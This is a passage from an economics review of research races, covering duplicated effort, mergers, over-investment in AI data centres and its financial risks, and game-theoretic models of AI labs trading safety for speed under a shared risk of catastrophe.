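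The firms therefore repeat the cheap work and neglect the expensive work. Letina showed that firms together always try too few approaches in a large class of models where they sell identical products and innovate to make them more cheaply. Subsidies would do the most good for approaches with high costs and high potential payoffs. Repetition has some benefit in this model, because firms that share an innovation charge less for it. Tougher price competition reduces repetition and increases the number of approaches firms try.

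### Crowding into the most rewarding problems

Researchers also choose which problem to work on. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, studied this choice with a fixed number of researchers, so total spending could not be excessive. They also assumed that a discovery is worth as much to its discoverer as to society. Competition still put too many researchers on the most rewarding problems.

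Their simplest case has two researchers and two problems. Solving one problem is worth 150 and solving the other is worth 100, and each researcher independently has a 50% chance of solving whichever problem they choose. If they split up, the expected total is 125. If both take the more valuable problem, it is 112.5. But each researcher expects 56.25, half of that total, from joining the other on the more valuable problem, and only 50 from working alone on the lesser one, so both choose the more valuable problem. With these chances of success, both choose the same problem when splitting up would produce more whenever the better problem is worth between about 1.33 and 2 times the other.

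The problem is worse when researchers can move on to new work. A planner would hurry less to solve the best problems, because they will still be there later, but a researcher who waits may lose them to someone else. Hopenhayn and Squintani calculate that, before counting these effects over time, the best allocation could be worth up to about 20% more than the competitive one. They expect the effects over time to be larger. Patents don't fix the problem, because they reward solutions but give nobody a claim on unsolved problems.

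A field can also be crowded because its problems are easy. Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The direction of innovation*, found that firms race towards easy but less valuable projects, and that they also take on difficult ones when they can keep a larger share of the benefits. Both results suggest that frontier labs put too much effort into abilities that are quick to improve and easy to sell. This could happen even if every lab used a different technique.

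### Rewards and shared results in science

Philosophers of science have asked a similar question about researchers who compete for credit. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined chemists trying to find the structure of a molecule by one of two methods. If they all pick the more promising method and it doesn't work, the whole community fails. A prize for the first to succeed can lead some of them to try the other method, because a less promising method with few users may give each of them a better chance of winning.

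Suppose the better method has a 50% chance of working with unlimited staff, the other has a 30% chance, and only one of them can work. There are 80 chemists, and each one added to a method closes about a tenth of the remaining gap to its maximum chance of success. If all 80 use the better method, their chance of success is 50%. Under Kitcher's formulas, chemists who want the prize settle at about 51 on the better method and 29 on the other, which raises the chance to 78%. The best division, about 43 and 37, would raise it to 79%. Competition for the prize leads to much more variety than if everyone chose the more promising method, but it still leaves too many people on that method, as Dasgupta and Maskin's result would suggest.

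The prize can fail to spread researchers across methods when an alternative needs a critical mass of people before it has much chance of working. No chemist gains by being the first to leave the favoured method, so a large community can get stuck on it. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory director who can move a whole group at once. Managers at frontier labs are well placed to do this because they can assign many researchers and a large amount of compute to a neglected approach.

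These results depend on strong assumptions, including that researchers know each method's prospects. *Division of Cognitive Labor*, a University of Pennsylvania research page, reports that Ryan Muldoon and a co-author slightly weakened two key assumptions and got qualitatively different behaviour. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2022) argues that the case for rewarding only the first discoverer also assumes that findings are replicable. If the first answer is often wrong, a second team can check it by repeating the work.

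Variety can also disappear because researchers learn from one another too quickly. In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, Zollman (2010) simulated scientists choosing between two methods using their own results and those of colleagues they heard from. If the better method has a few unlucky early trials and everyone hears about them, everyone may abandon it, and nobody then collects the results that would correct the mistake. When each scientist heard from fewer colleagues, the community took longer to agree but was more likely to settle on the better method. Strong initial opinions had a similar effect, though combining them with limited communication could prevent agreement.

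Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, found that limited communication helps mainly when the problem is hard, with few scientists, small samples or methods that differ only slightly in quality. Large experiments with clear results are less likely to mislead a whole community. Zollman's model therefore supports keeping some independent teams working on uncertain questions, but it is a weak defence of general secrecy among AI labs.

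### What merging two research programmes does

A merger removes some of the motives for repetition. In the example of the two labs on similar paths, a joint owner would receive the whole 12.5 from making their attempts independent, so it would pay 10 to do so. But a merger can also remove the competition that made an expensive approach worth trying.

Letina found that a merger reduces repetition and the number of approaches tried, or leaves them unchanged, unless it makes the firms more efficient. In the example with 100 approaches, a merger from three firms to two eliminates the third attempt at each of the cheapest approaches. If weaker competition also lets each remaining firm earn $10 billion more from its existing product, an innovation that replaces that product is worth $10 billion less to the firm, so nobody tries approaches costing between $900 million and $1 billion. This effect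 would be small for labs that earn little from their current models.

Denicolò and Polo (2018), in *Duplicative research, mergers and innovation*, showed that a merged firm may close one of its two research units and still be more likely to succeed than the two firms were before the merger. Suppose that a unit's chance of success is the square root of its budget in tens of billions of dollars, so that $10 billion guarantees success. If the discovery is worth $10 billion, two separate firms spend $3.2 billion in total and have a 64% chance that at least one succeeds. After a merger, spending falls to $2.2 billion and the chance to 56%. If the discovery is worth $25 billion, the separate firms spend $11.8 billion for a 95% chance, while the merged firm puts $10 billion into one unit and is certain to succeed.

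Concentration helps in the second case because one large budget reduces the risk of failure more than two smaller ones. If a $5 billion project fails 30% of the time, two independent $5 billion projects both fail 9% of the time. A single $10 billion project is better only if it fails less than 9% of the time. Frontier research may have economies of scale in computing, but no budget guarantees a new idea, so the certainty in the example is unrealistic. Denicolò and Polo note that mergers are more likely to increase innovation when the firms' projects are positively correlated, because a second project then adds less.

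A merger can also stop firms from waiting for each other's results. Das, Mayskaya and Nikandrova (2025), in *The Effect of Mergers on Innovation*, modelled two firms that can see each other's results but don't know whether a line of research can work. Each may slow down in the hope of learning from the other's spending, while a merged firm has no such reason to wait. The merged firm may reach the first breakthrough sooner but then block a follow-up that would take sales from its first product. Das and colleagues conclude that mergers are more attractive when success is highly uncertain than when firms are racing along a clear path.

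A joint project could run several teams at once, as wartime planners did when they pursued different ways of making material for an atomic bomb. It could compare early results, fund only the best design through the expensive stage, and spread attempts over time. Scherer gives an example in which each attempt costs $1,000 and has a 1% chance of success, and the discovery yields $25,000 a year. If all attempts must happen at once, the best plan is to make 108, for a 66% chance of success. With two rounds, the best plan allows up to 174 attempts, for an 83% chance, because the second round is unnecessary if the first succeeds. Competing labs would find it hard to spread attempts out this way, since each would have to wait while a rival went first.

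The difficulty is keeping the teams' approaches different. Scherer warns that parallel attempts within one organisation can become correlated if the organisation favours certain broad technical approaches. Suppose that sharing data and tools reduces the cost of a second team from 20 to 12. In the example with a 50% chance of success and a prize of 100, the joint project does better than two separate labs only if combining the teams raises their correlation by less than 0.32. Shared leadership, shared code and a single interpretation of early results could all raise it. Managers would also be under pressure to close whichever team seemed to be behind, and no rival would be left to continue that team's approach.

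## An estimate of over-investment fitted to AI company accounts

How much a race wastes depends on quantities that theory alone doesn't determine, such as how much of the market the winners take and how much more customers buy when prices fall. *The AI investment race* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026), a working paper by an economist at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which the world's central banks own, models AI investment as a contest. It sets the model's parameters from company accounts and disclosed deals. It estimates that firms invest about 1.5 times the efficient amount under cautious assumptions, and about three times the efficient amount if customers respond less to lower prices (less elastic demand).

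These ratios cover the capital that firms commit to AI, including data centres and chips. They do not measure how often labs repeat each other's research.

### Capital spending in 2026

The largest investors are Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, known as hyperscalers because of the size of their data centres. Company filings and earnings releases show combined capital spending of $155 billion in 2022 and $226 billion in 2024, with a forecast of $755 billion for 2026. About three-quarters of the 2026 total is for AI infrastructure, according to *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* (2026). *The gunslinger's dilemma* (Buntz, 2026) reports that by February, Amazon had announced plans to spend $200 billion during the year, Alphabet $175 billion to $185 billion, and Meta $115 billion to $135 billion. It also reports that Microsoft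 had spent $37.5 billion in a single quarter.

Buntz describes a trap like the one in the three-month rush example. A company that holds back while its rivals build could lose capacity, staff and customers, and struggle to regain them. Goswami (2026), in *The AI Investment Cycle*, likewise calls heavy investment the better choice for any large firm, whatever the others do.

### Why each firm commits too much

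In Rungcharoenkitkul's model, firms compete for a few dominant positions in a market where the winners take most of the revenue. As in a Tullock contest, a firm that invests more raises its own chances of winning and ignores that this lowers its rivals' chances.

Labs spend less on competing when more than one can win. In the earlier example, four labs spent 90 in total competing for a single prize of 120. They would spend 70 if there were two prizes of 60 and no lab could win both. Competition for a few dominant positions is therefore somewhat less wasteful than competition for a monopoly, but still costly.

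Firms also commit early to get a head start, before they know how large demand will be. Suppose a company would need $100 billion of data centres if demand turned out strong and $50 billion if it were weak. With no rivals, it could build $50 billion worth, wait a year and then decide on the rest. In a race it may build everything now, and if demand is weak, half its capacity will be surplus. Rungcharoenkitkul finds that this rush makes a bust more likely.

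### Why the answer depends on demand

A firm benefits from capacity only if it can sell the output, and selling more usually means charging less. The price falls for every firm, so the firm that expands bears only part of the lost revenue. When demand is less elastic, the price has to fall further, and more of the expanding firm's gain comes from its rivals.

A simplified contest with invented figures shows the size of this effect. Four firms each own 25 units of computing capacity and together earn $1,000 billion from it. Each firm's share of revenue equals its share of capacity. One firm then adds 10 units at a cost of $60 billion. In the elastic case, a 1% price cut raises sales by about 4%, so the price has to fall by about 2% to sell the extra output. In the less elastic case, it raises sales by only 1.25%, so the price has to fall by about 7%.

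| In $ billion | Elastic demand | Less elastic demand |
|---|---|---|
| Expanding firm's revenue | +92 | +74 |
| Rivals' revenue | −18 | −55 |
| Cost of the new capacity | −60 | −60 |
| All four firms together | +14 | −41 |
| Customers | +25 | +77 |
| Everyone | +39 | +36 |

The firm expands in both cases, because it gains $32 billion in the first and $14 billion in the second. The four firms' combined profit rises only if demand is elastic. When demand is less elastic, about three-quarters of the expanding firm's extra revenue comes from its rivals, compared with a fifth when demand is elastic. Its rivals have the same incentive to expand, so all four firms build past the point where another data centre raises the sector's combined profit. That point comes sooner when demand is less elastic, which widens the gap between what firms build and what would be best for them jointly.

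### How debt and shared deals deepen a bust

Over-investment lowers returns even if nothing goes wrong. Rungcharoenkitkul also found that when revenue disappoints, larger booms end in more disruptive busts. Debt makes these busts worse because repayments don't fall with revenue.

Suppose a company has borrowed $60 billion to build data centres that cost $100 billion. If it fails while the rest of the industry is healthy, a rival might buy the data centres for $70 billion, and the lenders would get their money back. If revenue is disappointing everywhere, the likely buyers are short of cash too, and AI chips have few other uses. The data centres might then sell for $40 billion, and the lenders would lose $20 billion. The low price would also reduce the value of similar chips that other firms have pledged as security, making those firms' loans harder to renew.

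Part of this loss is a transfer, since whoever buys the chips gets a bargain. Society loses when companies abandon half-built data centres, when chips end up in less valuable uses, or when frightened lenders turn away sound businesses.

Borrowing has grown quickly. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* (2025) reports that companies were taking on about $100 billion of AI-related debt every quarter. Meta alone sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025 and raised another $30 billion through a joint venture that kept the debt off its balance sheet.

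Circular financing also links firms. In a typical deal, a cloud company buys a $10 billion stake in a lab, and the lab promises to spend $10 billion on the cloud company's computers. If the lab fails, the cloud company loses both its stake and an expected customer, but it still has to pay for the data centre.

Using a network analysis, Rungcharoenkitkul finds that one firm's failure is more likely to bring down others through such links when the network is concentrated. If a failed lab had promised $100 billion of purchases to a single supplier that could survive a loss of $80 billion, the supplier would fail too. If five such suppliers shared the loss equally, all would survive. Spreading the exposure helps only up to a point, because all five would fail if they shared a loss of $500 billion equally.

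The data on these links are weaker than the data on capital spending. The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026), which used an earlier version of the model, notes that companies usually disclose little about the terms of such deals. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) points out that widely quoted totals of more than $800 billion mix signed contracts with announcements and letters of intent. The largest item, OpenAI's agreement to buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle over five years, is a reported contract whose terms are undisclosed. A lab may be able to cancel or renegotiate some of these commitments, which would protect the lab but leave its supplier with more unused capacity.

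### Canals, railways and the dotcom boom

The BIS compares AI with American canals in the 1830s, British railways in the 1840s, electrification in the late 1920s, and the internet in the late 1990s. In each case a real technical breakthrough attracted more capital than commercial returns could justify, and the reversal brought a recession. Rungcharoenkitkul, quoted in PYMNTS's *BIS Warns That AI Debt Could Turn Boom to Bust* (2026), wrote that AI investment is on course to outgrow all of these episodes after only three years, relative to its pre-boom level.

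That comparison probably exaggerates how unusual AI is. The AI series in the BIS report measures capital spending by a few fast-growing companies, while the railway series measures real investment in Great Britain and the 1920s series measures private fixed investment across the United States. Spending by a few leading firms can easily grow several times over while a national total barely changes. The sample also consists of booms that ended badly, so it can't show how often large technology investments pay off.

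A bust also doesn't prove the investment was a waste for society, since investors can lose money on something that customers keep using for decades. The Nightly's *What if the AI investment boom faces a chill that shocks markets*, an article from The Economist, notes that Britain's railway mania left track, tunnels and bridges that still carry passengers. The AI boom may leave less behind, because more than half of the capital spending goes on servers and specialised chips that become obsolete within a few years, although buildings and power supplies last longer.

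### How much of the excess is wasted

If firms invest 1.5 times the efficient amount, a third of their investment is excess, and if they invest three times that amount, two-thirds is. Three-quarters of 2026 capital spending goes on AI, so the excess that year would be roughly $190 billion to $380 billion. The loss to society would be smaller, because customers get some use from the extra computers, and only the cost beyond the computers' value is wasted.

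That excess may include little duplication, since data centres that serve different customers do not repeat each other's work. Duplicated research uses some of the capacity, but labs could duplicate a lot of research or very little, whether the industry has too many data centres or too few.

Counting customers' gains makes a large difference to the estimate of over-investment. In its annual report, the BIS measured the sector's surplus as revenue minus capital spending and debt service. This leaves out whatever customers gain beyond the price they pay, so a price cut that moves $50 billion from AI companies to their customers appears as a $50 billion loss. In the table above, the same accounting makes expansion look harmful when demand is less elastic, although the overall benefit is $36 billion. If the working paper's efficient level rests on similar accounting, some of the over-investment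 it reports is a transfer to customers. The estimate of three times the efficient level would be affected more, because lower prices give customers more when demand is less elastic.

The spending can be wasteful even when customers' benefits are counted. If each firm's share of revenue depended on the square of its capacity, the market would be closer to one where the winners take most. In the less elastic case, the extra 10 units would then bring the expanding firm about $153 billion, while their value to everyone would still be about $96 billion. The firm would build them even at a cost of $120 billion, and society would lose $24 billion. The case for waste therefore depends heavily on whether a small lead in capacity brings a large share of the market.

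Spillovers would also raise the efficient level of investment. According to the BIS, studies of individual tasks often find that AI cuts the time they take by 20 to 50%, but estimates for whole economies are much more modest. A 1% productivity gain in a $30 trillion economy, about the size of America's, would be worth $300 billion a year, similar to the possible excess. But only the part of that gain due to the extra investment should count in its favour. If two-thirds of the data centres would have produced nearly all of the benefit, the rest might still be wasteful.

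Shortages complicate the estimate too. The BIS reports bottlenecks in electricity, advanced chips and grid equipment. When the supply of chips can't grow quickly, a bidding war mostly raises their price, and the higher price is a transfer to chipmakers. Spending then overstates the resources that the race uses up. Scarcity also means that new computers are used straight away, which is some evidence against a present glut. But the BIS adds that shortages may encourage firms to sign long contracts for future capacity, which would leave them more exposed if demand fell.

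### Reasons to think the spending is justified

Rungcharoenkitkul accepts that potential demand is "clearly vast" and could justify a large expansion. The disagreement is about whether rivalry has pushed investment further than demand warrants.

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, make the opposite assumption, that firms are responding sensibly to a jump in productivity, and estimate how large a boom the investment implies. They arrive at 5 to 58 percentage points of additional cumulative economic growth by 2030, with AI making up 8% to 39% of the economy. The lower end requires only solid commercial success, while the upper end would be one of the largest economic changes in history. Firms that expect less growth but fear losing their place to rivals could also spend this much, so investment figures alone are not enough to tell which account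 is right.

A commentary in Caixin Global (2026) goes further, arguing that private firms naturally invest too little in AI because so much of the benefit goes to others. On this view, America's stock-market bubble corrects the shortfall, while China risks falling behind by investing too little. The commentary acknowledges that disappointed expectations could destroy a great deal of American capital. Its argument is stronger for research that others can build on than for a data centre whose owner can charge for every hour of use.

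Views also differ on how much harm a bust would do. In *Financing the AI boom*, also a BIS publication, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees judged in January 2026 that the risks to financial stability appeared moderate, though they expected firms to rely more on debt. The Economist's article likewise concluded that the financial system could probably absorb the losses, since large technology companies had paid for much of the construction from profits. Shareholders would bear the first losses, so those profits protect them less than they protect lenders.

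### What would count against the estimate

Strong revenue would make a bust less likely, but it would not refute the estimate. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout* (2026) gives a simple condition for AI infrastructure to pay for itself. Each year's AI revenue must cover

capital spending / L + running costs + r × K

where L is the useful life of the equipment in years, r is the cost of capital and K is the amount invested. With $500 billion of new equipment, running costs of $50 billion and a 10% cost of capital, the required revenue is $200 billion a year if the equipment lasts five years and about $267 billion if it lasts three. Firms could meet this condition and still have invested more than was efficient, because a contest can reduce profits without eliminating them. They could also miss it while their customers gained more than the investors lost.

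Evidence about customers' behaviour would be more informative. If customers buy much more computing when its price falls, demand is elastic and the estimate of three times the efficient level is too high. This test would need to separate labs' purchases from those of ordinary businesses and households, because labs may be spending money that their suppliers invested in them. If companies that build more capacity mostly serve new customers without reducing their rivals' revenue, business stealing is weak and even the estimate of 1.5 times would be hard to defend. A market that continued to support many profitable suppliers with similar shares would also count against the model, in which firms invest so heavily because they expect only a few to become dominant.

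## Models of AI races in which all share the risk of catastrophe

An investment bust would mostly hurt the companies that overspent and their lenders. Some economists have modelled races with a much larger danger, a shared hazard, meaning a risk that any one lab could cause a catastrophe that harms all the labs and the public. Going too fast only wastes money in the older patent-race models, but in these models it can also destroy everything the labs were competing for, and they may race anyway.

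### Giving up safety to get ahead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) began this line of work. In its model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. A team can finish sooner by skipping safety precautions, and the chance of disaster depends on how careful the winner was.

A simplified example with two teams shows how a leader can be pushed into taking large risks. Suppose each team values winning safely at 100, a rival's safe success at 50 and a disaster at 0. The follower can overtake only by accepting a chance of safety 20 percentage points below the leader's. If the leader took every precaution, the follower would expect 80 from overtaking and 50 from staying behind, so it would overtake. The leader can be sure of staying ahead only by cutting its own chance of safety to 40%, where the follower expects 20 either way. If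 the follower valued a rival's safe success at 80 instead of 50, the leader could take every precaution and stay ahead.

*Racing to the Precipice* concludes that more teams and more enmity between them can each increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. Extra teams do so partly because they tend to shrink the leader's margin. If teams' abilities fall at random on a scale from 0 to 1, the leader's average margin is 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five. Information can also increase the danger, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has more reason to cut precautions.

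*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed improves a firm's chance of arriving first, but leaves less for safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely if the firm succeeds. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, each puts a larger part of its own resources into speed. AGI then arrives sooner, and its arrival is more likely to end in catastrophe.

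When more than a critical number of firms compete, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for the winner. Suppose safe AGI is worth 100 to the winner, and a catastrophe costs every firm 1,000. With few firms and an 8% chance of catastrophe, the winner expects a gain of 12. If more firms enter and the chance rises to 15%, the winner expects a loss of 65. A firm that lets a rival win expects a loss of 150, because it bears the same risk without the chance of a prize, so it is still 85 better off winning.

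*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly argues that the shared catastrophe cancels out of the rivals' decisions. It cancels completely only if the rival would go ahead regardless and would be just as dangerous. A firm whose entry adds to the danger still has a reason to hold back, though perhaps not a strong enough one. In an article by the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), Bueno de Mesquita said that firms may support industry-wide rules because common limits reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. A lab leader can therefore sincerely call for regulation while investing billions in the race.

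Giving each firm in this race more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. When there are few, more resources can lower the chance of catastrophe, because firms spend part of the extra resources on safety. Above the critical number of firms, more resources raise that chance. A limit on computing power could therefore make a catastrophe more likely in a market with only two or three labs.

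### Releasing too early or waiting for a rival

Competition can also affect when a lab releases a finished model. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) modelled two firms that can each release a product now or test it privately and decide later. The product may be unsafe, and the firm would pay for only part of the harm. An early release reveals whether the product is safe, and the firm can withdraw an unsafe one. If the product is safe, the firm gets a larger share of the later market than a rival that waited.

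This head start is worth more when the two products tend to be safe or unsafe together. If the rival's product is unsafe, the firm will have the market to itself even if it waits, so a head start gains it nothing. Suppose each product has an 80% chance of being safe, private tests are perfectly reliable, and releasing early costs a firm 35 on average. If both products are safe, releasing early is worth 50 in later sales. With independent risks, both are safe 64% of the time, so releasing early brings in an average of 32, less than it costs, and the firms wait. With perfectly correlated risks, both are safe 80% of the time, so it brings in 40 and both firms release early. They would earn more if both waited, because neither gets a head start when both release early.

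Firms can also wait too long. If private tests reveal little and the products are very similar, each firm would like the other to release first so that it can learn from the result. Choi and colleagues found that the firms' joint profit can then be highest when both release early, even though only one or neither does. As products become more likely to be unsafe, firms go from releasing too early to waiting too long. When the risk is high enough, neither would release early even if they could coordinate.

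Similarity between labs therefore has a cost beyond duplication, because it gives each lab more reason to rush.

Liability can correct only part of this. Suppose customers gain $3 for every $1 of profit, so that a firm receives a quarter of the total benefit. If it also had to pay for a quarter of any harm, a firm without rivals would choose the release date that is best for society. Two firms under the same rule could still rush to beat each other. The model assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product and prevent further harm, so it fits recoverable accidents better than a permanent loss of control.

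### When two labs can slow down together

Labs might restrain themselves without an outside rule if each could respond to what the other did. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, modelled two firms that can change their speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances steadily, but more slowly than the firms can, and it limits how far their capabilities can safely go. If either firm exceeds that limit, a disaster may end both firms' profits. Pacing, in this model, means advancing no faster than the limit does.

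Suppose that developing at top speed raises a firm's profit by 40% a year, a rival doing the same lowers it by 30%, and safety knowledge advances at half the top speed. If two evenly matched firms race instead of keeping pace with safety knowledge, each adds 5 percentage points a year to its profit growth, which is half the difference between 40 and 30. If outpacing safety knowledge creates a risk of disaster below 5% a year, racing pays better and the firms cannot sustain a slowdown.

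If the risk is above 20% a year, racing cannot last. A leader would hold back for a while even against a rival that never slowed, because it would lose only 20 percentage points of profit growth, half of 40. Between 5% and 20%, both racing and pacing can last. Each firm races if it expects the other to race, although both would be better off pacing.

In this model, safety research reduces danger directly and can also let firms sustain pacing at lower levels of risk. If safety knowledge advanced at four-fifths of the top speed, the two thresholds would fall to 2% and 8%.

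Secrecy makes pacing harder, because a lab that hides its new models can build up a lead before its rival responds. With the original figures, a discount rate of 15% and a 6% annual risk of catastrophe, the firms could keep pacing if each saw the other's progress within about eight months. At a risk of 10%, the delay could be more than three years. If the delay were longer than the limit for that level of risk, each firm would do better to race.

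Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, studied a harsher case, in which a firm that stops can never restart, and the danger comes from developing the technology rather than from having it. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by the point where the risk of going further outweighs the extra profit, even for a firm whose rival has stopped. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, both may continue forever, which makes disaster certain.

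Better information can also backfire when firms only partly trust each other. When news travels faster, a firm loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, so neither may be willing to stop first. Even faster news solves this problem, because the first firm to stop knows its rival will quickly follow.

These results seem to conflict with the finding in *Racing to the Precipice* that information increases danger. In that model, however, teams learn about one another's abilities before making a single choice, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn about behaviour they can still respond to. Publishing evidence that labs are keeping to a limit might therefore help even if publishing a ranking of their capabilities would not. RAND concluded from its racing model that incentives will favour acceleration until coordination is based on common knowledge of the risks.

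### How much faster three racing labs go

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimated how much faster labs would go in a race than under a common rule. The model covers a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each choose a constant share of compute for capability research. Safety research gets 5%, and the rest goes to serving customers.

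A lab that slows down reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it is also exposed for longer to the danger from the AI systems it already has. In the main version of Gan's model, the benefit of the extra knowledge is larger, so slowing down reduces the overall danger.

Let V be the percentage by which the chance of avoiding catastrophe rises if all N labs take one month longer. If only one lab does so, the chance rises by about V / N, because each lab creates an equal part of the danger. The lab compares this gain with two losses from the delay. Discounting reduces the value of everything it hopes to own by r, which Gan sets at 0.25% a month. The lab also becomes less likely to win a commercial prize that makes up half of the industry's final value.

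When three labs are level, a month's delay reduces a lab's chance of winning the prize by about 1.7 percentage points, which costs it about 2.5% of its expected final value. Together with discounting, the month costs it 2.75%. Since the lab's own delay achieves only a third of V, V must be at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%, before the lab will accept the delay. In general, racing labs settle where

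V = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where V is the value of a month's delay by all the labs, N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how strongly a head start improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value. Gan uses 0.075 for κ, so a one-year head start over two level rivals raises a lab's chance of winning from 33% to 55%.

Under a common rule, all the labs slow down together, so none loses ground to the others and the industry gets the full V. The rule that maximises the labs' joint profit therefore slows them until V falls to r, or 0.25%. The table compares the results.

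| Situation | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Each lab counts all the danger it creates, but speed still helps win the prize | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| Speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |

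Racing raises the chance of catastrophe to 75%, which is 69 percentage points higher than under the common rule. The gap arises because labs compete for the prize and because each ignores the danger it creates for the others. Removing the contest for the prize first cuts the risk to 12%, closing 91% of the gap. If labs instead start by counting all the danger they create, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest after that closes only 39% of the original gap. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest closes 65% of the gap.

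The order matters because each cause makes the other worse. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the benefit of its own restraint will respond three times as strongly to any reward for speed as a lab that counts the full benefit. Fixing either problem alone therefore removes much of the danger, and the reductions from fixing each one alone add up to more than the whole gap.

The contest matters less if racing at full speed carries a 25% risk of catastrophe instead of 75%. Removing it first closes 69% of the gap and removing it second closes 20%, an average of 44%. Labs' disregard for the danger they impose on others then accounts for more of the gap on average than the contest does.

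Gan chose κ so that racing labs would put 50% of their compute into capability research. The calculation therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain that speed, but it isn't independent evidence that real labs would choose it. If a head start mattered half as much, racing labs would take about 29 months and the risk would be 49%.

### One lab's restraint and open publication

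A lab that slows down alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. If one of the three labs in Gan's model cut its capability research to the 0.06% that the common rule requires, the other two would cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The risk would fall from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction if the rule bound all three. A milder cut to 10% by one lab would lower the risk to 68%, compared with 52% if all three made it.

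When one lab slows down, its rivals may slow down a little too, because they are now more likely to win and so have more to lose in a catastrophe. With three labs, rivals follow a small slowdown with their own only if the prize is worth more than three times what each surviving lab keeps whether it wins or loses. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic and expect rivals to slow down if one firm can convincingly commit to a safer pace. These results don't show that a voluntary pledge by all labs would last. In Gan's model, each lab would gain by breaking it, since a month's delay at the agreed pace is worth 0.25% to the industry and a racing lab demands 8.3%.

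Requiring more safety research without limiting speed also reduces risk less than it appears to. If every lab put 25% of its compute into safety instead of 5%, racing labs would respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75%. The risk would fall to about 54%, compared with 4% under a common rule with the same safety share. Gan draws the same conclusion about the White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety controls but not speed.

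Full publication would work as well as a common rule in this model. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, all labs would advance together, so none could win the prize by working faster. Each lab's research would also advance the whole industry, spreading its benefits and dangers to everyone in the same proportion. A lab weighing the two would then choose the pace the common rule would set. Publication weakens the motive to do research, which is a drawback when the research is harmless but an advantage here.

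The result requires every finding to reach every lab immediately. A delay of a few months would restore part of the head start, and private research would restore more. Gan also leaves out foreign labs, which could use the published findings without joining the restraint. Research in the model also costs no money and affects only timing and danger. A lab that had to pay for research and give away the results would probably do even less than the common rule allowed, and might cut useful work along with dangerous work.

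### Do more labs mean more danger?

Additional labs do not make a race more dangerous in every model. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, found that the danger can be greatest with two competitors and fall as more join. In the model, each player chooses how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions raise a player's chance of winning a Tullock contest but also raise the risk of a catastrophe that affects everyone. That risk depends only on the least restricted technology.

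The next table shows values from Polborn's formula beside Gan's results. In the Polborn columns, winning is assumed to be worth a tenth as much as avoiding catastrophe. The contest is ten times as sensitive to a technological lead in the last column as in the column before it. The figures for a single lab come from removing the contest.

| Labs | Gan | Polborn, less sensitive contest | Polborn, more sensitive contest |
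|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 53% | 6.7% | 41.7% |
| 3 | 75% | 6.1% | 39.2% |
| 4 | 81% | 5.2% | 35.4% |
| 5 | 81% | 4.5% | 32.0% |

In Polborn's model, players are less reckless when they have more competitors, because relaxing the rules slightly is less likely to beat several rivals than one. A catastrophe would be just as bad for the player that caused it, however many rivals it had. More rivals also reduce each player's expected share of the prize, so it has less to lose, but this effect is smaller than the first as long as the player values surviving more than winning.

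Polborn's figures are for the safest stable outcome. A worse stable outcome always exists in which every player drops all restrictions, because no player can reduce the danger by being careful while the others are reckless. If the contest is sensitive enough to a small lead, this becomes the only stable outcome, even if winning is worth very little compared with survival.

In Gan's model, labs race harder as their number grows, partly because the model divides the danger equally among them. With five labs, each creates a fifth of the danger, so one lab's restraint reduces it less than it would with three. Gan also tried a version in which each lab creates a fixed amount of danger. In that version, the reward for speed is strongest with three labs, and each lab may slow down when more enter, as in Polborn's model. Total risk still rose with each lab added, from one to five, because there were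 more sources of danger.

The disagreement is therefore largely about whether an extra lab is an extra source of danger. A fourth lab that stayed behind would add little danger if only the most advanced model could cause a catastrophe, but more if any lab's training run could cause one. The added danger also depends on how similar the labs are. Two labs that each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe create a combined risk of 19%, but if both would fail for the same reason and in the same circumstances, the risk is still 10%. Because similar labs are more likely to fail together, an extra one adds less danger but also less insurance against failure.

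Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion. They assume a fixed pool of resources, so adding firms makes each one smaller, and firms respond by moving resources from safety to speed. This assumption fits the splitting of an existing industry better than the entry of a new lab with its own money. The models by Choi and colleagues and by Fudenberg and Koh have only two firms, so they don't directly show the effect of adding more.

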